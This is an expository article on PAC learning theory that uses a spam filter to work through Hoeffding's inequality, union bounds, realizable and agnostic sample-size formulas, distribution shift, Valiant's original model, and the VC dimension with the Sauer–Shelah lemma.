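# PAC learning, VC dimension and what a sample-complexity guarantee asserts

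## The learning problem and its vocabulary

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical framework for working out when a rule learned from examples will also do well on new cases. Its typical result is a sample-complexity guarantee, which states how many random examples a learner needs so that, with a stated confidence, the rule it returns has at most a stated error. That number depends on how rich a set of rules the learner may choose from. For yes-or-no predictions, the standard measure of this richness is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The framework belongs to both statistics and computer science. It differs from much of classical statistics in that it usually assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution behind the data, and its results hold for a definite, finite number of examples.

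Engineers at a mail service might want a filter that flags bad messages. They represent each message as an input x, in practice a list of features such as word counts and the age of the sender's address. Its label y is 1 if the message is bad and 0 if it is fine. An input with its correct label is called an example. The engineers collect n examples, called the training sample, and a learning algorithm uses the sample to produce a rule h that assigns a label to any message.

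The theory assumes that the examples are drawn from a probability distribution D over pairs (x, y). The engineers do not know D, and it may have any shape. It may even assign different labels to the same features, since two messages can have the same word counts even though only one is a fraud. In that case, no filter that uses only those features can classify every message correctly.

The assumption that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) links the sample to future mail: each example is a fresh draw from the same D. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi explain in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory* that independence makes each new example as informative as possible, while identical distribution means that every example gives information about the D that future messages will also come from. Mail can violate either condition. A campaign that sends the same text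 to a thousand mailboxes yields a thousand examples with little more information than one, and spammers who study the filter and reword their messages change D after the engineers have finished sampling. The calculations below cover neither case.

A loss is a number for how bad one prediction is. For the filter it is 0 if the label is right and 1 if it is wrong; someone predicting tomorrow's temperature would more likely use the squared difference. The risk of a rule, R(h), is its average loss over the whole of D, which for the 0–1 loss is simply the probability that h mislabels a random message. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows D. What the engineers can compute is the empirical risk Rₙ(h), the average loss on the sample:

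Rₙ(h) = (number of sample messages that h mislabels) / n

The rest of the theory is largely about how far apart these two numbers can be.

### One rule, chosen before the data

Suppose the engineers already have a filter, perhaps last year's, and draw n fresh examples only to test it. Every example is then an independent trial in which the filter errs with probability R(h), exactly like the toss of a biased coin. The average of the trials has R(h) as its expected value, and the law of large numbers guarantees that Rₙ(h) approaches R(h) as n grows. That law is silent on how close the two are at n = 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality fills the gap for any loss between 0 and 1:

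P( |Rₙ(h) − R(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

The probability here is over the draw of the sample. To get a usable margin of error, call the right-hand side δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|Rₙ(h) − R(h)| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

For n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, ln(2/δ) is about 3.69, and the margin is √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. A filter that mislabels 3% of the test messages therefore has a risk between roughly 1.6% and 4.4%, unless the test sample is one of the at most 5% of samples on which the statement fails.

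Improving accuracy takes much more data than improving confidence. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many examples. The margin depends on δ only through a logarithm, so reducing the chance of failure from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000 with the same data widens the margin only from 0.0136 to 0.0195.

The inequality is also conservative. As Bousquet and colleagues point out, it uses only the fact that the loss is bounded and ignores its variance, so it allows for errors that vary as much as fair coin flips, whatever the rule. The errors of a filter that errs 3% of the time vary much less, and the normal approximation would put its 95% margin near 0.0033. That margin is only approximate, however, while Hoeffding's inequality holds for every n and every D. The margin from Hoeffding's inequality also depends on the range of the loss. If the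 engineers assign a loss of 10 to blocking a legitimate message and 1 to letting a bad one through, the loss runs from 0 to 10 and the margin grows tenfold, to 0.136.

### A rule chosen after the data

A learner, however, picks its rule after looking at the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to that rule.

*Understanding Machine Learning*, by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, starts with a spam filter that memorizes every message its user has marked as spam. Suppose the filter flags a new message only if it is identical to one in memory, and the features are so fine-grained that no two messages are identical. On its training sample, the filter flags all the bad messages and passes the others, so its empirical risk is 0. On new mail it flags nothing, so if 40% of mail is bad, its risk is 0.4. Whichever sample the service had drawn, an engineer who put Rₙ(h) = 0 and n = 10,000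 into the formula above would wrongly conclude that the risk was below 0.014.

Bousquet and colleagues give an extreme case, a rule that assigns the correct label to every sample point and the wrong label everywhere else. If the features determine the label and no single message has positive probability, this rule has an empirical risk of 0 and a risk of 1.

This is consistent with Hoeffding's inequality. For each fixed rule, there is a set of good samples, of probability at least 1 − δ, on which empirical risk is close to risk. These sets can differ between rules, and the memorizing filter is always built from a sample that is bad for it.

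The same problem can arise without memorizing. Suppose engineers fill in a random table of labels for each of a million filters by flipping coins, before anyone has looked at the mail, and then test all the filters on 20 messages. Any given filter has one chance in 1,048,576 of labelling all 20 correctly, but the chance that at least one of the million does so is about 61%. If the engineers pick that filter for its perfect score, it will still do no better than a coin flip on new messages. Using the sample only to choose among filters that were already fixed is enough to make the score misleading.

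One solution is to set aside some examples before training and test the learned filter on them. The filter was chosen without using these messages, so the margin of 0.0136 holds again. This method is sound and standard, but it has two limits. If the engineers study the test errors, adjust the filter and test it again on the same messages, the new filter depends on the test data and the calculation no longer applies. Testing also requires a filter that has already been trained, so it can't establish in advance how many training examples will be enough, as a sample-complexity guarantee must.

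### Restricting the choice: ERM and the union bound

The other solution is to restrict the learner, before it sees any data, to a set of rules called the hypothesis class H. H might contain all filters that flag a message if it includes some word from a short list, or all filters that add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. The most natural learner is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which returns a rule in H with the lowest empirical risk. Whether ERM is safe depends on H. If H contains every possible function, ERM may return the memorizing filter, because its empirical risk of 0 is the lowest possible.

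The choice of class also brings in knowledge about the problem. Bousquet and colleagues summarize this in the pseudo-equation "Generalization = Data + Knowledge". With a narrow class, a bad rule is less likely to fit the sample by chance, but the class may contain no good rule.

For a class with finitely many rules, N of them, the repair takes one elementary fact, the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. For each rule in H, consider the event that the sample is bad for it, meaning that its empirical risk and its risk differ by more than ε. Hoeffding's inequality applies to every one of these events, because each concerns a single rule that was there before the data. Adding up N of them gives

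P( some h in H has |Rₙ(h) − R(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2N·exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving as before, with probability at least 1 − δ every rule in the class satisfies

|Rₙ(h) − R(h)| ≤ √( (ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

Uniform convergence means that sample error is close to true error for all rules at once. The guarantee therefore covers whichever rule the learner picks, regardless of how it picks the rule or how much it has examined the data.

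The margin depends on the number of rules, N, through the term ln N, which grows slowly. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.0136 for one rule, 0.0230 for a thousand and 0.0296 for a million. Choosing freely among a million rules thus slightly more than doubles the margin. Keeping it at 0.0136 would require about 47,000 examples instead of 10,000.

Uniform convergence also shows how good the ERM rule is compared with the best rule the class has to offer. Write ĥ for the output of ERM, h* for the rule in H with the lowest risk, and ε for the margin. Then R(ĥ) ≤ Rₙ(ĥ) + ε, by uniform convergence. Next, Rₙ(ĥ) ≤ Rₙ(h*), because ERM picked the lowest empirical risk. Finally Rₙ(h*) ≤ R(h*) + ε, by uniform convergence again. Chained together:

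R(ĥ) ≤ R(h*) + 2ε

The difference R(ĥ) − R(h*) is the excess risk. For the million filters it is at most 0.059. The filter that ERM returns can still be poor. If the best of the million misclassifies 30% of mail, ERM could return one that misclassifies nearly 36% and still satisfy the guarantee.

The engineers can treat rules differently. Bousquet and colleagues describe a refinement in which each rule gets its own share p(h) of the failure probability, the shares add up to 1, and ln(1/p(h)) replaces ln N. If the engineers give last year's filter a share of one half and split the rest evenly among a million new candidates, the old filter's margin drops from 0.0296 to 0.0148, while each new candidate's rises only to 0.0302. This works even for an infinite list of rules, as long as the shares still sum to 1. But the engineers must set the shares before the data arrive. Otherwise they could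 give a share of 1 to whichever rule fit the data best, which would repeat the fallacy of the memorizing filter.

For richer classes the union bound becomes loose because it adds up the probabilities of the bad events as if they never overlapped. Two filters that disagree on one message in a billion are counted separately, though almost the same samples are bad for both. A filter with 1,000 adjustable weights, each stored in 64 bits, belongs to a class of up to 2^64,000 rules. Then ln N is about 44,400, and at n = 10,000 the margin exceeds 1, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway. A margin of 0.05 would take nearly 9 million examples. That number also depends on how the computer stores the weights. At 32 bits per weight it would be half as large, though the filters would behave almost the same. If the weights are real numbers, N is infinite and the bound is uninformative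 however many examples there are.

### Origins

A way past this obstacle existed before the term PAC learning. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, observed that Bernoulli's theorem covers the frequency of one event, while many applications need the probabilities of a whole class of events from one sample. Instead of counting the rules in a class, they counted the different ways the class can split a finite sample, a number that may be small even when the class is infinite. From this they derived a sufficient condition for uniform convergence under any distribution. They had these results in draft by July 1966 and announced them in 1968. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, came to the subject from computer science and defined learning as acquiring a program without explicit programming. The examples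 follow a distribution "determined arbitrarily by nature", and the learner must, with high probability, find a program that is almost always right. It must also do so in polynomial time, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis had no reason to require. In 1989 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues joined the two lines of work in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*. They extended Valiant's model from logical formulas to regions of Euclidean space and showed that, computing time aside, a class is learnable under every distribution exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

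## Reading the guarantee: error, confidence and assumptions

The union bound gave a margin of error for a sample of known size. PAC learning reverses this calculation. The engineers choose the error they can accept, then use the theory to calculate how many examples to use. The definition combines several claims in one sentence, and much of its meaning depends on their order.

### The definition

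The original definition belongs to the realizable setting, in which some rule in the class makes no errors on D. A hypothesis class H is PAC learnable if there exist a learning algorithm A and a function m(ε, δ) with this property:

*For every ε and δ between 0 and 1, and for every distribution D on which some rule in H has risk 0: if A receives n ≥ m(ε, δ) i.i.d. examples from D, then with probability at least 1 − δ it returns a rule h with R(h) ≤ ε.*

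The number ε is the accuracy parameter and δ is the confidence parameter. The sample complexity of H is the smallest m(ε, δ) with which some learner succeeds.

Agnostic PAC learning drops the condition on D, which may now be any distribution at all, and changes the last requirement to

R(h) ≤ (lowest risk of any rule in H) + ε

Here ε limits only the excess risk. If some filter in the class is perfect, the lowest risk is 0 and the two requirements are the same, so an agnostic learner also works in the realizable setting.

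### One sample size for every distribution

The definition fixes the algorithm and the sample size before D, so the engineers can calculate m(ε, δ) before they have seen any mail. The number holds whatever the mail is like, so it has to be large enough for the hardest distribution.

The order of the quantifiers is easy to get wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, puts "for every distribution" and "every target" before "there is an algorithm" in its definition. Taken literally, this lets the algorithm depend on the target. An algorithm that ignores the data and outputs the target would then qualify, and every class would be learnable with no examples. The monograph's next theorem restricts learnability to classes of finite VC dimension, so the wording is clearly a slip, but a similar slip might be harder to spot in an unfamiliar guarantee.

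Letting the sample size depend on D, while keeping one algorithm for all D, gives a different but legitimate theory. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) studies how fast the error falls when the constants in the rate may vary with the distribution. Finite classes do very well by this standard. Suppose H has 1,000 filters, one of them is perfect under D, and every imperfect one has a risk of at least 10%. The chance that at least one imperfect filter labels all 200 examples in a sample correctly is at most 1,000 × 0.9²⁰⁰, less than one in a million. So 200 examples almost certainly lead to a perfect filter. But the engineers can't work out that 200 examples are enough, because they don't know the 10% figure.

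A class can even be learnable under one of the two theories and not the other. Suppose mail comes in numbered campaigns, and campaign k consists of k distinct messages. Each rule in the class flags some messages from one campaign and passes all other mail. Under any fixed realizable D, the bad messages belong to a single campaign, so there are finitely many of them. If a learner memorizes them, its average error falls exponentially as the sample grows. But the class is not PAC learnable, because no sample size works for every D. Whatever n the engineers choose, D may be spread over a campaign with far more than n messages, and the learner then has to guess most of their labels.

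Hanneke and Moran (2026) proved in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* that, in the agnostic setting, the excess risk for every finite class with at least two rules can fall exponentially under each fixed distribution. The best guarantee that is uniform over distributions falls only as 1/√n. These results are compatible because the worst distribution for 100 examples need not be the worst for 10,000. Engineers would eventually see the exponential learning curve on their own mail, but only the uniform guarantee gives them a number to plan with.

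### What δ refers to

For a fixed D, the probability in the guarantee is over the draw of the training sample. If 1,000 mail services each draw their own sample from D and train a filter on it, then with δ = 0.05 the expected number of services whose filter has a risk above ε is at most 50. A service cannot tell from the guarantee alone whether its own filter's risk is above ε.

Once a service has trained its filter, the filter's risk is a fixed number, and the messages that arrive the next day have no bearing on δ. "95% confidence" refers to the random draw of the training sample, not to the chance that the filter is right about a given message. The chance of a mistake on one new message, taken over the random draw of both the sample and the message, is at most ε + δ. This is because the filter errs with probability at most ε unless the sample was unlucky, which happens with probability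 at most δ and might produce a filter that is always wrong. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 6%.

### What ε refers to

The last step in the definition averages the error over new inputs. A filter with a risk of 1% that handles 10 million messages a day makes about 100,000 mistakes a day, and ε does not restrict which messages it gets wrong.

If a group of messages makes up a share p of all mail, the error rate within the group can be as high as ε/p. With an overall error limit of 1%, the filter can misclassify 20% of the messages in a newsletter format that accounts for 5% of mail, and every message in a language that accounts for less than 1%. The same arithmetic applies to rare labels. If only 1% of mail is bad, a filter that flags nothing has a risk of 0.01 and still meets the guarantee.

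The engineers can limit the error on a particular group by sampling from that group and applying the guarantee to it, or by shrinking ε for all mail. Limiting the error on newsletters to 1% the second way would require ε = 0.0005, which in the realizable setting takes 20 times as many examples. One in 20 of those would be a newsletter, so the sample would contain about as many newsletters either way.

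### Deriving the realizable sample size

For a class of N rules, often written |H| = N, the proof is short enough to show where each assumption comes in.

1. Call a rule bad if its risk is above ε. A bad rule labels one training example correctly with probability below 1 − ε. This uses identical distribution: the example has to come from the same D that defines the risk.
2. A bad rule labels all n examples correctly with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ. This uses independence, which allows us to multiply the probabilities.
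3. By the union bound, the chance that at least one bad rule gets through all n examples without an error is at most N(1 − ε)ⁿ, and this is at most N·exp(−εn). This uses the finite size of the class, and the fact that the engineers fixed the class before they saw the data.
4. ERM returns a rule with no errors on the sample, so it can return a bad rule only if one got through. This uses realizability, since the perfect rule in H ensures that the lowest empirical risk is 0.

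Requiring N·exp(−εn) to be at most δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ( ln N + ln(1/δ) ) / ε

With 1,000 filters, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ln N is 6.91 and ln(1/δ) is 3.00, so the engineers need 991 examples. Replacing (1 − ε)ⁿ with the exponential simplifies the formula and barely changes the answer here, which would otherwise be 986.

Only the fourth step needs realizability. Ngo's lecture slides, *Computational Learning Theory*, use this in a corollary stating that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule that the learner finds consistent with all n examples has a risk of at most (ln N + ln(1/δ))/n. Engineers who doubt that any perfect filter exists can still apply this bound if their filter makes no errors on the sample. Without realizability, though, they can't promise in advance that the learner will find such a filter.

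The slides also work through conjunctions, rules that flag a message if it meets every condition on a list. With 20 yes-or-no features, each feature can be required, forbidden or ignored, so there are 3²⁰ such rules, or about 3.5 billion. At the same ε and δ, 2,497 examples are enough.

### Deriving the agnostic sample size

If no filter is perfect, a single error no longer rules a filter out, and the engineers have to compare error rates. The excess risk of ERM is at most twice the uniform-convergence margin derived earlier, so that margin may be at most ε/2:

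√( ln(2N/δ) / 2n ) ≤ ε/2

n ≥ 2·ln(2N/δ) / ε²

This argument still assumes i.i.d. examples and a finite class fixed in advance. It also assumes a loss between 0 and 1, so that Hoeffding's inequality applies. It does not assume anything about how well the best rule performs.

For the same 1,000 filters, the sample size rises from 991 to about 212,000, mostly because ε is squared. The first error shows that a filter with a risk of 1% is imperfect, and that error takes about 100 messages on average to appear. Telling a filter with a risk of 30% from one with a risk of 31% means detecting a gap of n/100 errors over n messages against random fluctuations that grow like √n, and the gap exceeds the fluctuations only when n is in the thousands. These formulas give sufficient sample sizes, and sharper formulas exist for many classes.

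| Rules N | ε | δ | Realizable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 991 | 212,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 2,073 | 428,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1,682 | 350,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 9,904 | 21,200,000 |

As with the margin for a single rule, raising confidence takes far fewer extra examples than improving accuracy. Cutting the chance of failure from one in 20 to one in a million only about doubles the number of examples needed, while cutting ε by a factor of 10 takes 10 times as many in the realizable setting and 100 times as many in the agnostic one.

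Because higher confidence requires few extra examples, the realizable guarantee at 991 examples is stronger than it looks. The bound N·exp(−εn) holds for every ε, so the engineers can set ε = 0.02 with the same sample. The chance that the filter's risk exceeds 2% is then at most about 2.5 in a million. A service with an unlucky sample will therefore almost always have a filter only slightly worse than promised. Many theorems instead bound the average risk over samples, which for this class is at most (1 + ln N)/n, or 0.8%.

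However small δ is, it covers only the chance of an unlucky draw. If there is a 1% chance that a fault in data collection has filled the sample with duplicates, the engineers can't be 99.9999% confident in their filter, even if they set δ to one in a million.

### When examples depend on each other

The extreme case of dependence is a sample that consists of n copies of one example. If the engineers draw one message from D and store it 991 times, each copy taken by itself has the distribution D, so the first step of the proof still holds, but the second step fails. A filter with a risk of 2% classifies 991 independent examples all correctly with probability 0.98⁹⁹¹, about two in a billion. It classifies all 991 copies correctly with probability 0.98, the same as for a single example, so the copies provide no additional evidence.

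Real data usually lie in between. Young (2026), in *How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?*, calculated how much information is lost when neighbouring pixels resemble each other. An image with L pixels on each side and a correlation range of r pixels is equivalent to about (L/r)² independent examples, up to constants and logarithmic factors. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with a correlation range of 30 pixels therefore has a million labelled pixels but is equivalent to roughly 1,100 independent examples.

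Young proves that this many are available by keeping only single pixels separated by gaps somewhat longer than r, treating them as independent, and adding the small remaining dependence to the probability of failure. Young then proves that no algorithm can extract more by constructing an image from r-by-r tiles, where every pixel in a tile repeats the same example. This is a milder version of the 991 copies. The result also affects testing, because if analysts set aside random pixels as test data, most of them have near-duplicates in the training data, and the resulting confidence intervals can be too narrow by a factor proportional to r. Analysts can avoid this by holding out whole blocks separated from the training pixels by about the correlation range.

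Similarly, *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data* (2025) shows that in nonlinear regression, which predicts numbers, ERM keeps its usual rate if n is replaced by an effective sample size. So a guarantee can still hold when the data are dependent, but someone has to know how quickly the dependence fades with distance or time. The original guarantee didn't need this assumption about D.

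### When the distribution changes

Independent examples may also come from different distributions, for instance if the mail changes while the engineers are collecting it. The realizable proof still mostly works. The probability that a rule classifies all n examples correctly is the product of its probabilities of classifying each one correctly, which is at most (1 − R̄)ⁿ, where R̄ is the rule's average risk over the distributions sampled. The guarantee therefore applies to the average of the past months' mail, but not to next month's mail.

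For future mail they need some measure of how far the new distribution Q is from the old one, P. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. "The filter mislabels the message" is such an event, and its probability is the risk. It follows at once that

risk under Q ≤ risk under P + TV(P, Q)

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), which deals with classifiers whose subjects adapt to them, states the inequality for any loss between 0 and 1. Suppose the filter has a risk of 1% under P, and 3% of future mail is of a kind that never occurred under P, while the rest is as before. Then TV is 0.03, and the future risk is at most 1% + 3% = 4%. If the filter is wrong about all of the new mail, which is what spammers who study it will aim for, its risk is 0.97 × 1% + 3% = 3.97%, so the bound is nearly exact.

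An agnostic guarantee can weaken by twice as much. Moving from P to Q can raise the error of the learner's filter by up to TV and lower the error of the best filter in the class by up to TV, so an excess risk of at most ε under P becomes at most ε + 2·TV under Q. With the same numbers, the bound rises from 1% to 7%.

The inequality is useful only for small changes. If half of the mail is new, it allows a risk of 51%, and if P and Q do not overlap, TV is 1 and the bound is vacuous. The training sample contains no information about Q, so the engineers have to get TV another way. They should also check which definition a source uses. *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* (2025) defines total variation as the integral of |p − q|, where p and q are the two densities, which is twice the distance used here. The 3% change in the mail would be 0.06 under that definition.

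### Valiant's model and the errors it covered

Ngo's slides call the realizable bound for finite classes "Valiant's Theorem", and textbooks generally credit PAC learning to Valiant's 1984 paper. That paper used a different model, which suits a mail service fairly well.

Valiant's learner receives only positive examples, which here are bad messages. It can also make membership queries, which ask an oracle whether any message it chooses is bad. With high probability, it must return a rule that never flags a good message and misses at most a small fraction of the bad ones. A single parameter bounds both that fraction and the probability of failure. The learner must also run in polynomial time and return a rule from the class.

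The two guarantees allow different mistakes. Under a PAC guarantee with ε = 0.01, the filter may mislabel up to 1% of all mail, and all of those mistakes may be legitimate messages that it blocks. Under Valiant's guarantee with the same ε, the filter blocks no legitimate mail and lets through at most 1% of the bad mail. This 1% is a share of the bad mail rather than of all mail because Valiant's distribution covers only positive examples. Valiant also mentioned a version that allowed errors on both sides, with a second distribution over the negative inputs and a separate limit on each kind of error. By 1988 Angluin was presenting the criterion in nearly its present form, with one distribution over all inputs, a label for each example and two parameters.

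For more than 40 years, nobody had worked out which classes are learnable in the original model. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, answered the question for finite sets of inputs, after dropping the requirements on running time and on the form of the output. When inputs have k yes-or-no features, a class is learnable exactly when every set of positive examples that fits some rule in the class has a short certificate. A certificate is a series of queries, each chosen using the earlier answers, after which every rule in the class that fits the answers labels the whole set as positive. It is short if the number of queries is polynomial in k.

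The learner for this result draws some bad messages, asks the certifying queries and collects all the rules in H that fit the answers. It then flags a message only if all of those rules flag it. The true rule is among them, so the filter never flags a good message. It also misses few bad ones, by the same argument as in the finite-class proof. The filter depends only on the queries and their answers, so if there are at most q queries, there are at most 2^((k+1)(q+1)) possible filters. The one the learner returns makes no errors on its sample. Substituting this bound on the number of filters for N gives a sample size that grows roughly as kq/ε.

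Banning false positives makes some very simple classes unlearnable. One example is the class of rules that flag either every message or every message except one. Its VC dimension is 1, the lowest possible for a class with more than one rule. A PAC learner can flag everything except a message that it has seen with the label "good". Its error exceeds ε = 0.01 only if the exceptional message makes up more than 1% of messages and is missing from the sample. With 300 examples, the chance of that is below δ = 0.05. Valiant's learner must never flag a good message, and any message that it has neither seen nor asked about might be the exception. With 30 yes-or-no features there are over a billion possible messages, so to flag 99% of them safely, it would have to check about a billion.

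Queries do help with other classes. Suppose the inputs are points in the plane and each rule flags all the points on one side of a straight line. Hanneke and colleagues note that this class is not learnable in Valiant's sense from positive examples alone. With queries, the learner can certify a sample of any size using three well-chosen points. It takes the smallest convex polygon around its positive examples, extends the two edges that meet at one corner, and adds a third line to form a triangle containing the whole polygon. It then asks about the triangle's three corners. If all three are positive, so is everything inside. A suitable triangle passes this test for at least one corner of the polygon, and the learner can try the corners in turn. The method extends to higher dimensions, though not yet in polynomial time. But if the learner may ask only about points with coordinates 0 or 1,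 the corresponding class is again unlearnable, because it includes the rule that flags every point and the rules that flag all but one.

Without queries, the effect of the ban depends on what the learner may return. If it may return any rule, H is learnable, with or without the ban, exactly when the class of all finite intersections of rules in H has finite VC dimension. The ban changes the condition for proper learners, which must return a rule from H. Natarajan, who characterized proper learning without false positives in 1987, conjectured that the same characterization would hold when both kinds of error count. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) disproves this. For proper learners that use no randomness, *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) shows that the standard axioms of set theory do not settle learnability.

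## Measuring a hypothesis class: shattering and VC dimension

The sample-size formulas above contain ln N, so they give no finite sample size for an infinite class. Suppose the filter flags every message whose sender's address is less than t days old, where t can be any real number. On 100 messages from addresses of different ages, the filter's output changes only when t passes one of those ages. Each threshold flags the messages from the k youngest addresses, for some k from 0 to 100, so the class produces only 101 labellings of the sample. Thresholds that label the sample identically have the same empirical risk, so on this sample the infinite class behaves like a class of 101 rules.

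### The growth function

The growth function Π(m) is the largest number of different labellings that the rules in H can produce on any set of m points. It depends on H but not on D, because the maximum is taken over all sets of m points. It can't exceed 2ᵐ, the number of ways to label m points with 0 or 1.

For the age thresholds, Π(m) = m + 1. If the filter instead flags addresses whose age lies in an interval, it flags either no messages or a consecutive run of them in order of age. Then Π(m) = m(m + 1)/2 + 1, which is 5,051 labellings for 100 messages.

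The growth function replaces N in the guarantees for infinite classes. It cannot be substituted directly into the union bound, because the labellings it counts depend on the sample, and the union bound requires a list of events fixed before the data are drawn. A valid proof requires an extra argument, but the growth function still enters the guarantee only through its logarithm.

### Shattering

A class shatters a set of m points if its rules produce all 2ᵐ labellings of them. Some rule then fits those points perfectly whatever their labels are, so a perfect fit on them is no evidence that the rule will do well elsewhere.

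The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If the class shatters arbitrarily large sets, d is infinite. Shattering d points takes at least 2ᵈ different rules, so a finite class of N rules has d ≤ log₂ N. For example, a class of a million filters has a VC dimension of at most 19.

Finding d takes two proofs:

1. Exhibit one set of d points and show that the class shatters it.
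2. Show that the class shatters no set of d + 1 points, wherever they lie.

The textbook chapter *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* notes that proving the VC dimension is at most d is usually much harder than proving it is at least d, because the proof has to show that no set of d + 1 points can be shattered.

### Rectangles, worked in full

Suppose the filter uses two numerical features and flags a message if each feature lies within its own range. On a plot of one feature against the other, every such rule is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, and it flags the points in it. The rectangle may be as small as a segment or a single point.

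The first proof uses the points (2, 3), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 2), which form a diamond. For any nonempty subset of these points, the smallest rectangle containing the subset flags none of the others. If (2, 3) is not in the subset, every point in the subset has a height of at most 2, so the top of the rectangle is at 2 or lower and (2, 3) lies outside. The same argument works for the lowest, leftmost and rightmost points. A rectangle far away from all four points flags nothing. Rectangles can therefore produce all 16 labellings, so d is at least 4.

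For the second proof, from any five points we select a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest one, breaking ties arbitrarily. This selects at most four points, since one point may fill two roles, so at least one is left over. Any rectangle containing the selected points extends at least as far as all five points in every direction, so it also contains the leftover point. No rectangle can therefore flag the selected points without flagging the leftover one. Since the five points were arbitrary, no five points can be shattered, and d = 4.

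With k features instead of two, the same argument gives 2k, because there are 2k extremes to select.

| Class | VC dimension | A labelling that no rule produces |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds: flag everything below t | 1 | Two points, only the larger flagged |
| Intervals on a line | 2 | Three points, only the outer two flagged |
| Axis-aligned rectangles in the plane | 4 | Five points, only the selected extremes flagged |
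| Halfspaces in k dimensions | k + 1 | k + 2 points, split as described below |

The value of d for thresholds holds only if the filter's direction is fixed. If the engineers may also choose to flag everything above t, the class shatters two points and d rises to 2.

A halfspace is everything on one side of a line, a plane or its equivalent in higher dimensions. A filter that adds up k weighted features and compares the total with a threshold is a halfspace in k dimensions. The class of these halfspaces shatters the k + 1 points consisting of the origin and the points one unit along each axis, because the threshold sets the label of the origin and each weight can then set the label of one other point. No set of k + 2 points can be shattered, so the VC dimension is k + 1. By Radon's theorem, any k + 2 points can be split into two groups whose convex hulls (the smallest convex regions containing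 them) overlap. If a halfspace contained one group and excluded the other, any point in the overlap would have to lie on both sides of the boundary, which is impossible.

With 1,000 features, d is therefore 1,001 for real-valued weights and at most 1,001 for weights stored in 32 or 64 bits. But the number of stored filters depends heavily on the number of bits.

### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

The VC dimension gives the largest m at which the growth function still equals 2ᵐ. The Sauer–Shelah lemma shows that it also limits the growth function from then on:

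Π(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

Here C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m. Vapnik and Chervonenkis published the result first, and Sauer and Shelah each found it independently in 1972.

For d = 3 and m = 100, the sum is 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751. A class of VC dimension 3 can therefore produce at most 166,751 of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.27 × 10³⁰) possible labellings of 100 points.

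The proof is by induction, illustrated here with the same numbers, 100 points and d = 3. We assume the lemma holds for 99 points and set aside one of the 100 points, x. Each labelling that the class produces on the other 99 points extends to x with one label or both, so the number of labellings of all 100 points is the number of labellings of the 99 plus the number of those that extend with both labels. By assumption, the first number is at most 161,800. The labellings that extend with both labels can't shatter any three of the 99 points, because the original class would then shatter four points, those three and x, which is impossible when d = 3. These labellings therefore have VC dimension at most 2, and the lemma for d = 2 limits their number to 4,951. The total is therefore at most 166,751. For general d and m, the sums combine in the same way by the rule that generates Pascal's triangle.

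When m is larger than d, the sum is at most (em/d)ᵈ, so its logarithm is at most d·ln(em/d). With d = 3, the logarithm of the exact sum is 12.0 for 100 points and 25.8 for 10,000. If the class could produce every labelling, the logarithm would rise from 69 to 6,931. A finite VC dimension is enough for learning because the logarithm then grows much more slowly than m. The lemma also implies that a growth function either equals 2ᵐ for every m or is eventually no larger than a polynomial.

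Intervals reach the limit exactly, with 5,051 labellings of 100 points. Half-planes have d = 3 but produce at most 9,902, far below the 166,751 that the lemma allows. Counting a class's labellings directly, when possible, may therefore give a better bound than d alone.

### Common errors

Half-planes have a VC dimension d of at least 3 because they shatter the corners of any triangle. One shattered set of three points is enough, even though no half-plane flags the two outer points of three on a line without also flagging the middle one. Proving d < 3 for a class requires showing that it shatters no set of three points. Similarly, a VC dimension of 4 does not mean that a class can label every set of four points in all possible ways. Rectangles shatter the diamond, for example, but not four points on a line.

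Another error is to move the points between labellings. Shattering five points requires a single arrangement that works for all 32 labellings. If the points could move, a rectangle could match any labelling, for instance by having the points it should flag placed together in one corner, away from the others.

The number of parameters also doesn't determine the VC dimension, though people often count parameters instead of proving what d is. The two numbers happen to be equal for thresholds (1), intervals (2) and rectangles (4). But a half-plane is described by two parameters, an angle and an offset, while the class of half-planes has d = 3. A filter that flags x when x is less than w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀ has a thousand parameters but is still a threshold, so d = 1.

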